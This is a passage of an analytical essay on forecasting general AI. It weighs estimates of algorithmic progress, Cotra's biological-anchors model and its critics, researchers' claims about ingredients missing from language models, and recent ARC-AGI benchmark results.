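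How much of the improvement seems to come from better algorithms depends on the performance standard used. If the standard is easy, an old method can soon reach it with a few more computers, so the new method saves little. If the standard is hard, the old method might need an enormous amount of computation or never reach it, so nearly all the improvement seems to come from better algorithms.

Researchers can rarely rebuild old models, so they usually estimate algorithmic progress indirectly. They work out how much improvement the growth in computation explains and attribute the rest to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists estimate technological progress as the output growth that labour and capital don't explain. Anything else researchers don't account for, such as better training data, therefore counts as algorithmic progress.

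### Three estimates

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles and other standard texts. It fitted a formula in which errors shrink with larger models, more training text and the passage of time. The computation needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3.

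Over nine years, the trend would cut the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of about 22,000. Ho and colleagues did not observe a reduction that large in their data, and they warned against relying on the extrapolation. They attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in language models to increased computation and the rest to algorithms.

Predicting words is a long way from most of what people want AI to do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They assumed that

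*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is the computation used to train it and *b* is the quality of its algorithms. To find *k*, they needed models built to the same recipe with different amounts of computation. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168, and among the leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

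This figure depends heavily on which model family is used to estimate it. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several levels on an index of ten tests, it draws a line through the models that reached the level with less training computation than any earlier model. The computation needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

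### Why the estimates differ

MIRI measured catch-up progress, meaning how fast developers can match, with less computation, a level that somebody has already reached. Catching up can be easier than leading because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. The usual accounting leaves out the computation that went into the large model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training computation.

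The estimates also cover different kinds of training. The 2024 study covered only pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers now train models further, for instance to reason at length before answering, and the two later estimates include some of the benefit. Reasoning at length also takes more computation per answer, which none of the estimates include.

A few unusual models can distort MIRI's lines. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the levels, and it used a great deal of computation. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less. The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* acknowledges that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. The line for this level falls nearly 30,000-fold a year, while the line for the next level up falls only twofold.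 The first line is still steep without Grok 3, but the slopes vary too much to give a precise average.

The statistical models have a different weakness, which is that they treat all developers as having equally good algorithms at any given time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability. Improvements shared by all developers reduced the computation needed by a factor of only 7.5, while the computation used for the leading models grew nearly 5,000-fold.

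Another measure uses the price of running models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell by a factor of 3.2 a year for openly available models. This is close to the 2024 estimate for pretraining. Epoch AI's reviewer puts overall progress at about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, and acknowledges that his estimate might change for trivial reasons. Algorithms have clearly improved quickly, but these estimates are too uncertain for a forecaster to choose between rates of 3 and 30 times a year.

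### A few discoveries, or many?

An appeal to future algorithms depends partly on whether the trend reflects a steady supply of discoveries. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing innovations from a modern language model and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most innovations reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions would give a factor of 21.7, but the innovations together achieved only a factor of 7.9 because their effects partly overlapped.

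Gundlach and colleagues then compared two designs at different scales. The older one, the LSTM, reads a text in order and keeps a running memory of it. The transformer, introduced in 2017, can relate any word in a passage directly to earlier ones. It needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to meet an easy standard and 29 times less to meet a harder one. The researchers extended these curves to about 10^22 calculations, the level the trend among notable models had reached by 2023, and estimated that switching to early transformers cut the computation needed by a factor of 352. Dividing computation better between larger models and more text cut it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted, by 2.6. The combined reduction is a factor of about 3,360, and the first two changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

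The measured trend can therefore continue without any new discovery. Suppose developers keep building the same kind of transformer and use more computation each year. Their models' efficiency relative to an LSTM of the same capability would grow every year, by 63 percent in one of Gundlach and colleagues' calculations. The same models would stay twice as efficient as a plain transformer. Both figures are correct, but the first is not evidence that people keep finding better algorithms.

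Their own extrapolation is also bold, because the largest model they trained had only 29 million adjustable numbers. Epoch AI calls it heroic to extend the results of such small experiments to runs with about 100,000 times more computation. None of the experiments tested the effect of training data, which may explain much of the rest.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Meta's Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with Alibaba's later Qwen3, trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 does much better on the tests, but Llama 2 is probably better at recalling obscure internet forums of 2008. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that separated the effects of model design and training text. The design changed from GPT-2 (2019) to the more recent OLMo-2, and the text changed from a 2019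 collection of web pages to a larger, better filtered one from 2025. The change in text mattered more, although the article calls it naive to conclude that work on models contributed little.

If better data explains most of the trend, the trend is good evidence that developers can improve models at tasks for which they can collect or create examples, but weaker evidence that anyone will find a new way of learning.

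### Putting a number in place of the algorithm

Forecasters use these rates to avoid having to describe the missing algorithm. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which it rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". A forecaster who believes general AI needs a million times today's effective compute can then expect it in six years, with the unknown algorithm represented only by the factor of 3.

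The factor may come from a different field. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* starts from the rate measured in computer vision, a factor of about 2.5 a year, and multiplies it by a "domain transfer multiplier", because progress towards transformative systems may be faster or slower. Users must choose this multiplier by judgement, since nobody can measure progress in reducing the compute a system needs before the system exists.

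### Biological anchors

The most influential forecast of this kind is the 2020 report on "biological anchors" by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020.
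2. Reduce that requirement by half every two to three years, up to a limit, to allow for better algorithms.
3. Halve the price of computation about every two and a half years.
4. Let the budget for the largest training run grow from $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years until it reaches about 1 percent of the economy of the richest country.

The year in which the budget can buy the required computation is the year in which transformative AI becomes affordable.

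Cotra based the first step on biology. She put the brain's computation at roughly 10^15 calculations a second. A person reaches adulthood in about 10^9 seconds, so learning as efficiently as a child would take about 10^24 calculations. At the other extreme, she estimated that repeating all of evolution would take about 10^41. She gave most weight to figures in between, which assume a network that computes about as much as a brain but learns as inefficiently as the networks of 2020. She also gave a 10 percent chance that none of the figures was high enough.

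As a simplified example of how the steps combine, suppose that the methods of 2020 would need 10^33 calculations, that this requirement halves every two and a half years, and that a dollar bought 10^17 calculations in 2020.

| | 2025 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations needed | 2.5 × 10^32 | 3.9 × 10^30 |
| Calculations per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | 2.6 × 10^19 |
| Largest budget | $1 billion | $181 billion |
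| Calculations the budget buys | 4 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^30 |

In 2025 the budget falls short by a factor of about 600,000, and in 2040 it is just enough. If the requirement instead halved every 8.4 months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, the budget would be enough in 2031. If the requirement halved at the original rate but started at 10^30 calculations instead of 10^33, the budget would be enough in 2032.

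In *Biological Anchors*, according to the blogger Scott Alexander (2022), Cotra estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. In a later post, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credits her with foreseeing the present boom but says that dates around the 2050s no longer seem plausible. Epoch AI reports his view that she underestimated algorithmic progress, which may have made her median date more than a decade too late.

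Cotra's forecast of a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2052 can't have failed yet, but the rate of algorithmic progress it assumed could be compared with data within a few years. Measured progress turned out to be faster than she had assumed.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded MIRI, disputed the first step in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that the computation a task needs depends on the method used, so the amount used by evolution, a human childhood or a 2020 neural network doesn't reveal how much an unknown method will need. As an analogy, he noted that nobody would forecast general AI for the year in which computers use 20 watts, even though a brain runs on about that much power.

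Defenders of the report replied that it doesn't assume AI will work like a brain. They treated the estimate more as an upper bound, reasoning that if the methods of 2020 would succeed with 10^33 calculations, a better method would need fewer. Yudkowsky answered that an upper bound doesn't show how far below it the true number is, so it can't justify a median date in the 2050s. The bound also holds only if known methods would succeed with enough computation. Critics such as Larson reject that assumption because they think present methods lack something essential.

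Alexander considers another reply, that the model already includes the search for a method. A computer could in principle play perfect Go by examining every possible continuation, although this would take far more computation than exists in the world. Everything programmers have learned about Go can count as reducing the computation needed for something that was already possible, which is what algorithmic progress measures. He also gives a counterexample, in which a Victorian scientist forecasts space travel from the improvement of ships. The Victorian argues that a rocket is just a more efficient ship, because someone could always stand a long enough ship on its end and climb it into space.

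The Victorian example shows that anyone can describe an invention as a more efficient version of some absurd earlier method. That doesn't mean the past rate of improvement in ships predicts rockets. A forecaster needs a reason to think that today's programs are related to general AI as early Go programs are to later ones, rather than as ships are to rockets. The fact that language models do many tasks their developers never listed is some reason to think so, but the rate of algorithmic progress is not.

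Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and opinion has since moved towards his dates. This supports his guess that her forecast was too late more than it supports his objection to her method, because correcting one of her own parameters produces much of the same shift.

### Enough hardware

Older forecasts often left out algorithms. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the human brain performs about 10 trillion calculations a second, by comparing the retina with computer programs that do similar work and scaling up the result. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010, and he thought suitable software would follow because researchers with powerful enough machines would find out how to use them. Japan's Earth Simulator passed his figure in 2002, but no general AI had appeared by 2010.

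His defenders can say that he only set the figure too low, and that the software did begin to arrive once there was far more hardware. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most clever algorithms would never have appeared if computation had stayed expensive, because researchers find them by trial and error. Gundlach and colleagues add that an innovation whose benefits grow with scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers without large computers might overlook it. More hardware may therefore be needed to discover some algorithms, but it isn't enough by itself.

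Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the hardware-first argument in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They argued that faster computers are not enough, and that the software would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought, which doesn't double on a schedule. They described a "complexity brake" that slows progress because the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further.

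Kurzweil replied a week later that software had also improved exponentially. He cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of about 43,000. He also argued that the brain cannot be too complex to understand, because the human genome, which contains the brain's design, compresses to about 50 million bytes.

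The planning problem Kurzweil cited shows that algorithms can improve faster than hardware, but the improvement came in an exceptional period. Algorithms for linear programming, which is that kind of problem, became only 9 times faster between about 2001 and 2020, according to a study that Ho and colleagues review. That study and the one behind Kurzweil's example used different test problems, so their results aren't strictly comparable. Across computer science as a whole, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) reports that researchers created 23 new families of algorithms in the 1970s and improved 34 percent of the existing families, and that both rates later fell. Some of those algorithms may already have been as good as they could be.

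The size of the genome limits how much information the brain's design contains, but not how long people will take to work out what that information does. The genome's size also leaves out what a growing body and its surroundings contribute. Allen and Greaves gave no measure of the complexity brake. Like Deutsch's claim, their claim about understanding now depends on language models not being generally intelligent.

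### Cheaper is not the same as possible

To measure algorithmic progress at a task, researchers need at least two methods that can do it. The trends therefore leave out tasks that nobody has solved yet, which are the ones a forecast of general AI concerns.

MIRI's post contains a good forecast of the first kind. It predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would match the test score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released a year earlier, with about 20 times less training computation, and gave an 80 percent range of 2 to 200 times. One critic, who considered the method unreliable, forecast about 13 times, so the two predictions were similar despite a long argument over the statistics. Now that the date has passed, anyone can score these forecasts using the mix of tests that made up the index in 2025. But even if both were right, they would show only that a score already reached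 in 2025 could later be reached with less training computation.

Faster algorithms sometimes turn an unsolved problem into a solved one. In the same research on planning problems, 62 percent of the cases in one collection went from more than a day to an average of 104 seconds. But programmers already had methods for these problems that were just too slow. The trend is strong evidence that general AI will come if present methods for it are also just too slow, but if it needs something those methods would not produce at any scale, the trend is evidence only that the field attracts talented people and money.

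Reasoning models offer a more encouraging precedent. Ho and colleagues found that someone who extended the trend in capabilities from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. Every model that set a new record in that period used the new reasoning methods, so a forecaster could have predicted the scores roughly correctly without knowing which methods would produce them. But the trend didn't show which tasks those methods would help with.

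### Measurements that would help

Researchers ran 2019 programs for solving logical puzzles on 1999 computers, and programs from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. The two combinations solved about as many puzzles. AI researchers could run a similar experiment with training methods. They would give 2026 methods only as much computation as a large 2020 training run used, give 2020 methods as much as a 2026 run used, and test both on tasks that no system could do in 2020. If only the new methods succeeded, and the old ones stopped improving as computation grew, this would be direct evidence that better algorithms make new abilities possible.

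The experiment should also hold the training data fixed, since otherwise better data could explain the result. Epoch AI calls for larger versions of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments and for estimates of progress after pretraining. If the transformer's advantage keeps growing at larger scales while other innovations contribute little, the inference from past progress to future discoveries weakens. Finding many separate innovations that each save substantial compute would strengthen it.

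Another test would come if companies stopped increasing the computation they use for training. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* predicts that progress at the frontier would then slow significantly. Epoch AI notes that capabilities rose over the past year with little growth in training computation, and thinks better data is the more likely cause. Researchers could study the causes of further gains by listing tasks that no system can do today and recording, as systems master them, whether more computation, new data or a new algorithm was responsible. If new algorithms repeatedly enabled systems to do tasks for which developers had no training examples, the measured trend in algorithmic progress would begin to support the forecast that future algorithms will produce general AI.

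## Claims that present systems lack a named ingredient

In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction author, declared that technology would soon transform humanity beyond recognition. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, report that he was surer of this outcome than of the process, which he called "not important" and said nobody could yet predict. Several leading researchers now think the process matters a great deal, because present systems lack a particular ingredient and general AI will not arrive until someone supplies it.

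Experiments can provide evidence for or against a claim that present systems lack a particular ingredient, because such a claim is at least partly about the technology. By contrast, Fisher and Severini regard most disputes about the future of AI as philosophical disagreements over the history of technology rather than the technology itself.

### Six accounts of what is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says that language models lack a world model, an internal simulation that animals use to predict the results of their actions. He thinks text contains too little information about the physical world to teach one. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10^14 bytes in all. That is about as much data as a large language model's training text,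 which would take one person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

LeCun wants systems to learn from video by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel. A driver needs to know that the car ahead will brake, but not how the leaves beside the road will move. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds such systems.

He has also argued that language models are bound to go wrong because they write one word at a time. If each word has a chance *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of *n* words stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 1 in 1,000 and *n* is 10,000, that probability is about 1 in 22,000. But the formula assumes that a model never notices and corrects its mistakes. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its first reasoning model, o1, did better the longer it reasoned, which is the opposite of what the formula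 predicts.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, says the missing ingredient is learning from experience. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that a language model learns what a person would say next, whereas an animal learns what will happen next and soon finds out whether it was right. A language model also normally stops learning when its training ends, so someone who uses one at work may have to correct the same mistake every week.

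Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel two months later that an age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. His main evidence was that models generalise much worse than people. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, while a model may fix one bug in a program by introducing a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first. He expects larger versions of present systems to keep improving but thinks something important will still be missing. He said he had ideas about what it was but could not discuss them freely, so outsiders cannot test them.

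Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that general AI may need one or two more breakthroughs, and he mentions continual learning, long-term planning and better memory. He thinks so because present systems are uneven. The same model can perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad and make mistakes on elementary problems. But in December 2025 he also said that scaling present systems might be enough to produce general AI, so its arrival without any breakthrough would not contradict him.

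The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks AI needs symbolic components, parts that apply explicit rules to symbols. A calculator can multiply numbers that nobody has multiplied before, because its rule works for any numbers. Marcus argues that a neural network, which learns from examples, becomes unreliable when a problem differs too much from those examples. In July 2025 he wrote that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated him, because they did better on some tests when they could write and run computer code.

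François Chollet, a software engineer, thinks a language model stores a huge number of small programs during training and retrieves whichever fits the problem. A new problem may fit none of them, so a general system must be able to assemble a new program when it meets the problem. In October 2024, ARC Prize, a nonprofit Chollet cofounded, proposed doing this by combining neural networks with program synthesis, an automatic search for a program that fits some examples.

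The network would guide the search. If a program has five steps and each step has 100 possible operations, there are 100^5, or 10 billion, programs to try. If a network can narrow each step to the five most promising operations, only 5^5, or 3,125, remain. Chollet thought language models without such a search were a dead end. According to Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, he said OpenAI had set back general AI by five to ten years by drawing money away from other approaches.

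The six claims differ in how soon anyone could check them:

| Researcher | Date | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Said in January 2025 that within five years nobody sensible would make a language model the central part of an AI system | Language models remaining at the centre of the best systems in 2030 |
| Sutton | No deadline | A system that masters new jobs as people do, although its numbers stay fixed after training |
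| Sutskever | 5 to 20 years from November 2025 for a system that learns as well as a person | Nothing that outsiders can check until he names the ingredient |
| Hassabis | About a 50 percent chance of general AI by 2030 | General AI without a breakthrough, though he allows for this |
| Marcus | No general AI in 2026 or 2027 | A system without symbolic parts that reasons reliably on unfamiliar problems |
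| Chollet | Has moved his forecast of general AI earlier | A system that adapts to new problems as efficiently as people without assembling new programs |

Hassabis and Chollet have also proposed tests of general AI itself. Hassabis would train a system only on what physicists knew before Einstein's discoveries and see whether it came up with relativity. Chollet says general AI will have arrived when nobody can write new tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines. Passing either test would not show whether the machine needed the missing ingredient.

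In the earlier notation, where G(*a*) means that *a* is generally intelligent, each critic claims that

∀*a* (G(*a*) → X(*a*)),

where X(*a*) means that *a* contains the ingredient. One program with general intelligence and without the ingredient would refute this. Critics can apply the same reasoning to narrower abilities, which someone can check sooner. In either case, observers have to be able to tell whether the ingredient is present, and companies publish little about how their best systems work.

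### What researchers told the AAAI

In a survey for a report on the future of AI by AAAI (2025), a leading association of AI researchers, 76 percent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 67 percent of the 475 respondents worked in universities and 19 percent in companies. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that 53 percent were in North America.

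The report's panel of 24 researchers named several gaps, including long-term planning, continual learning, causal reasoning and a structured memory of past events. These overlap with the ingredients that Sutton, LeCun and Hassabis name. University researchers may judge the companies' methods more independently than company staff do, but few have trained the largest models.

The question set no deadline and did not say which approaches were current. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when the first reasoning models were appearing. A respondent who expected reasoning models to lead to general AI would have answered "likely" if they considered those models a current approach and "unlikely" if they considered them a new idea. The 76 percent figure shows widespread doubt about existing methods, but it can't be scored as a forecast.

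### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet's claim has had the clearest test, because he built the test himself. He published its first version, a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains that each puzzle consists of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Two to six pairs of grids illustrate an unstated rule, such as "remove everything except the largest shape". The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers should not help much.

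During its 2025 contest, ARC Prize displayed the words "AGI remains unsolved. New ideas still needed." on its website. The contest used ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that 1,455 teams entered and the best solved 24 percent of the private puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaced the grids with simple video games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* says that people with no instructions solved all 135 of them. A player has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. The score for each level is

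(human actions / machine actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1, and later levels count for more. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A machine that finishes a level with twice as many actions as that person earns 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many earns 1 percent.

ARC Prize planned to stop models once they had used five times as many actions as humans, so any level a model finished would earn at least 4 percent of that level's credit. Under that limit, a model with a total score of 0.50 percent could have finished at most an eighth of the levels, weighted by importance. The launch scores were therefore low because models rarely finished a level, not just because they played slowly.

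The scores on all three tests have risen quickly:

| Test | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 | December 2024 | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
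| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

The best score at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 was originally reported as 0.37 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The April revision of the test's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026), gives 0.50 percent for Opus 4.6. The next models scored lower, with 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

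When GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent on the test in July, the blogger Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the line on the chart would put a perfect score within reach by the end of the year. Alberto was partly mocking people who reason this way, but two months later they looked right.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra, each with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats 62.7 percent as the figure to compare with Sol's 7.8 percent. Astra still appeared to hold the record at the beginning of October 2026.

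### Did the new ideas arrive?

The scores could mean that Chollet was wrong and present methods only needed more work, or that the new ideas he called for had arrived. In June 2024 Patel asked him what he would conclude if a language model solved 80 percent of ARC-AGI-1. Chollet said this might well be general AI, but he would like to see it from a model that had learned only "core knowledge", meaning basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

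Six months later OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. It reached the score but did not meet the condition, because it had learned from an enormous range of material, including ARC-AGI-1's own public training puzzles. Chollet said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way "never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison 2024). He guessed that it searched through possible chains of reasoning much as program synthesis searches through programs. An OpenAI researcher described its predecessor, o1, as "just" a language model with reinforcement learning, and said that o3 came from doing more of the same.

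OpenAI has not published its full method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar one. The model writes several attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check. A correct attempt gets a reward *r* of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Each attempt then receives a weight,

(*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempts get a weight of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then changes the model's numbers to make the reasoning in the correct attempts more likely and that in the wrong ones less likely.

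Was this a new algorithm? The computer scientist Ronald Williams published the basic rule for learning from such rewards in 1992. The transformer dates from 2017, and in 2022 Google researchers showed that language models solve more problems when a prompt leads them to write out their steps. OpenAI's achievement was to make these parts work together at a large scale. The answer depends on the definition someone chose before looking:

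| Definition of a new algorithm | Do reasoning models such as o3 qualify? |
|---|---|
| A network design other than the transformer | No, as far as outsiders know |
| A basic learning rule that nobody had published before 2020 | No, as far as outsiders know |
| A training recipe that no leading model had used before 2024 | Yes |
| A search that builds and checks explicit programs | Disputed |

o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 refutes the claim that the puzzles needed a new algorithm if we use either of the first two definitions, but confirms it if we use the third. Nobody had agreed on a definition in 2024, so Chollet and his critics could each treat the result as support for their own view.

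Chollet and colleagues identify a "refinement loop" as the main theme of the 2025 contest. Like AlphaEvolve, a system with such a loop repeatedly revises and tests a program, in this case one for a single puzzle. This is close to the search Chollet had recommended. Another result on the contest's puzzles suggests that symbolic methods can help. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network. On its own, AlexNot solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025 with 24 percent, it scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, did much better, scoring 92.5 percent without the contest's limits on computation.

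Astra's results are even easier for more than one side to claim. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models", writing each game's rules as logical statements and inventing a shorthand to track what had happened. LeCun could point to the world model, Marcus to the symbols, and Chollet to the way Astra built something like a program for each new game. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, all established kinds of work.

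Each of the critics' names for a missing ingredient can describe either a function or a mechanism, so the names alone don't settle who is right. Astra seems to have a "world model" if the term means any internal description that lets a system predict what its actions will do. But writing out the rules of a game doesn't qualify if the term means a network that learns from video by predicting abstract summaries. LeCun's engineering proposal is for the mechanism, but his argument that machines need to predict the consequences of their actions supports only the need for the function.

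Memory raises a similar problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) credits the gain to two changes. One setting kept the model's reasoning from earlier moves, which the official harness discarded after each action, and the other summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the resulting 38.3 percent with the official 7.8 percent. That is nearly a fivefold gain rather than a tripling, so the two figures may not cover the same games.

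The model was the same in both cases, so at least part of the gap came from how people had connected it to the test. It would have been wrong to conclude from the official score that language models needed a new kind of memory for these games. Sutton's point still holds, because the settings preserve what a model has written during a game but don't change its weights. It would start the next game without what it had learned in this one.

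### "Never" claims that someone has checked

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program would beat every human chess player unless it had general intelligence. He imagined that such a program might sometimes get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue could only play chess, so Hofstadter's speculation was false.

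LeCun made a similar claim in January 2022. He said that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too, but no text explains this, so no model trained only on text, even a future "GPT-5000", would ever know it. Within about a year, OpenAI's text-trained models were answering this kind of question correctly. LeCun was wrong about this example, though he may still be right that such models understand much less about objects than a child does.

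The third case concerns planning. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued that language models cannot plan by themselves. In 2024 he and two colleagues tested o1 on problems about stacking blocks. The best ordinary language model had solved 62.6 percent of them, and o1 solved 97.8 percent. When the researchers replaced the words for blocks and actions in the same problems, o1's success rate fell to 52.8 percent.

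*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* classified o1 as a "large reasoning model" (LRM), a different kind of system, so the claim about language models could stand. The distinction had a basis, because OpenAI had trained o1 differently. But someone who counted o1 as a language model would have said that the claim about stacking blocks had failed. The claim should have specified whether a language model with additional reinforcement learning still counted as a language model.

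Some claims of this kind still hold. Marcus has argued for years that language models will keep making things up unless engineers add something else. OpenAI reported that Astra made things up in 4.2 percent of cases on the company's internal tests, compared with 12.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a much stricter independent measure, the rate fell from 92 to 51 percent, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The problem persists on both measures. Marcus's claim would be easier to refute if he said how low the rate must fall to count as a solution and which additions would make a system more than a language model.

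These "never" claims failed in different ways. Hofstadter was wrong that chess requires general intelligence, while LeCun underestimated how much a model could learn from text. Neither mistake implies that world models or symbols are unnecessary for general AI. We also can't tell from these examples how often such claims fail, because people remember the embarrassing ones.

### The charge that sceptics retreat

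Optimists make the same accusation against sceptics that Marks makes against enthusiasts. They say sceptics call each task easy once a machine has done it, then name another. The sceptic's confidence does not fall as the remaining gap shrinks. ARC Prize might seem to do this, since it has replaced its test twice and the next version is already under discussion.

Sceptics reply that a passed test may have been a poor measure of the ability. Deep Blue's victory revealed more about chess than about thinking. The first ARC puzzles are another example. In September 2026 Cognizant reported that a model with only 75 million adjustable numbers had solved about 76 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It had learned only from ARC data, in a little over four hours on a single chip. It could not hold a conversation or write a program, and it solved only about 17 percent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.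 A score of 76 percent on ARC-AGI-1 therefore doesn't require general intelligence, or even much skill at slightly harder puzzles of the same kind.

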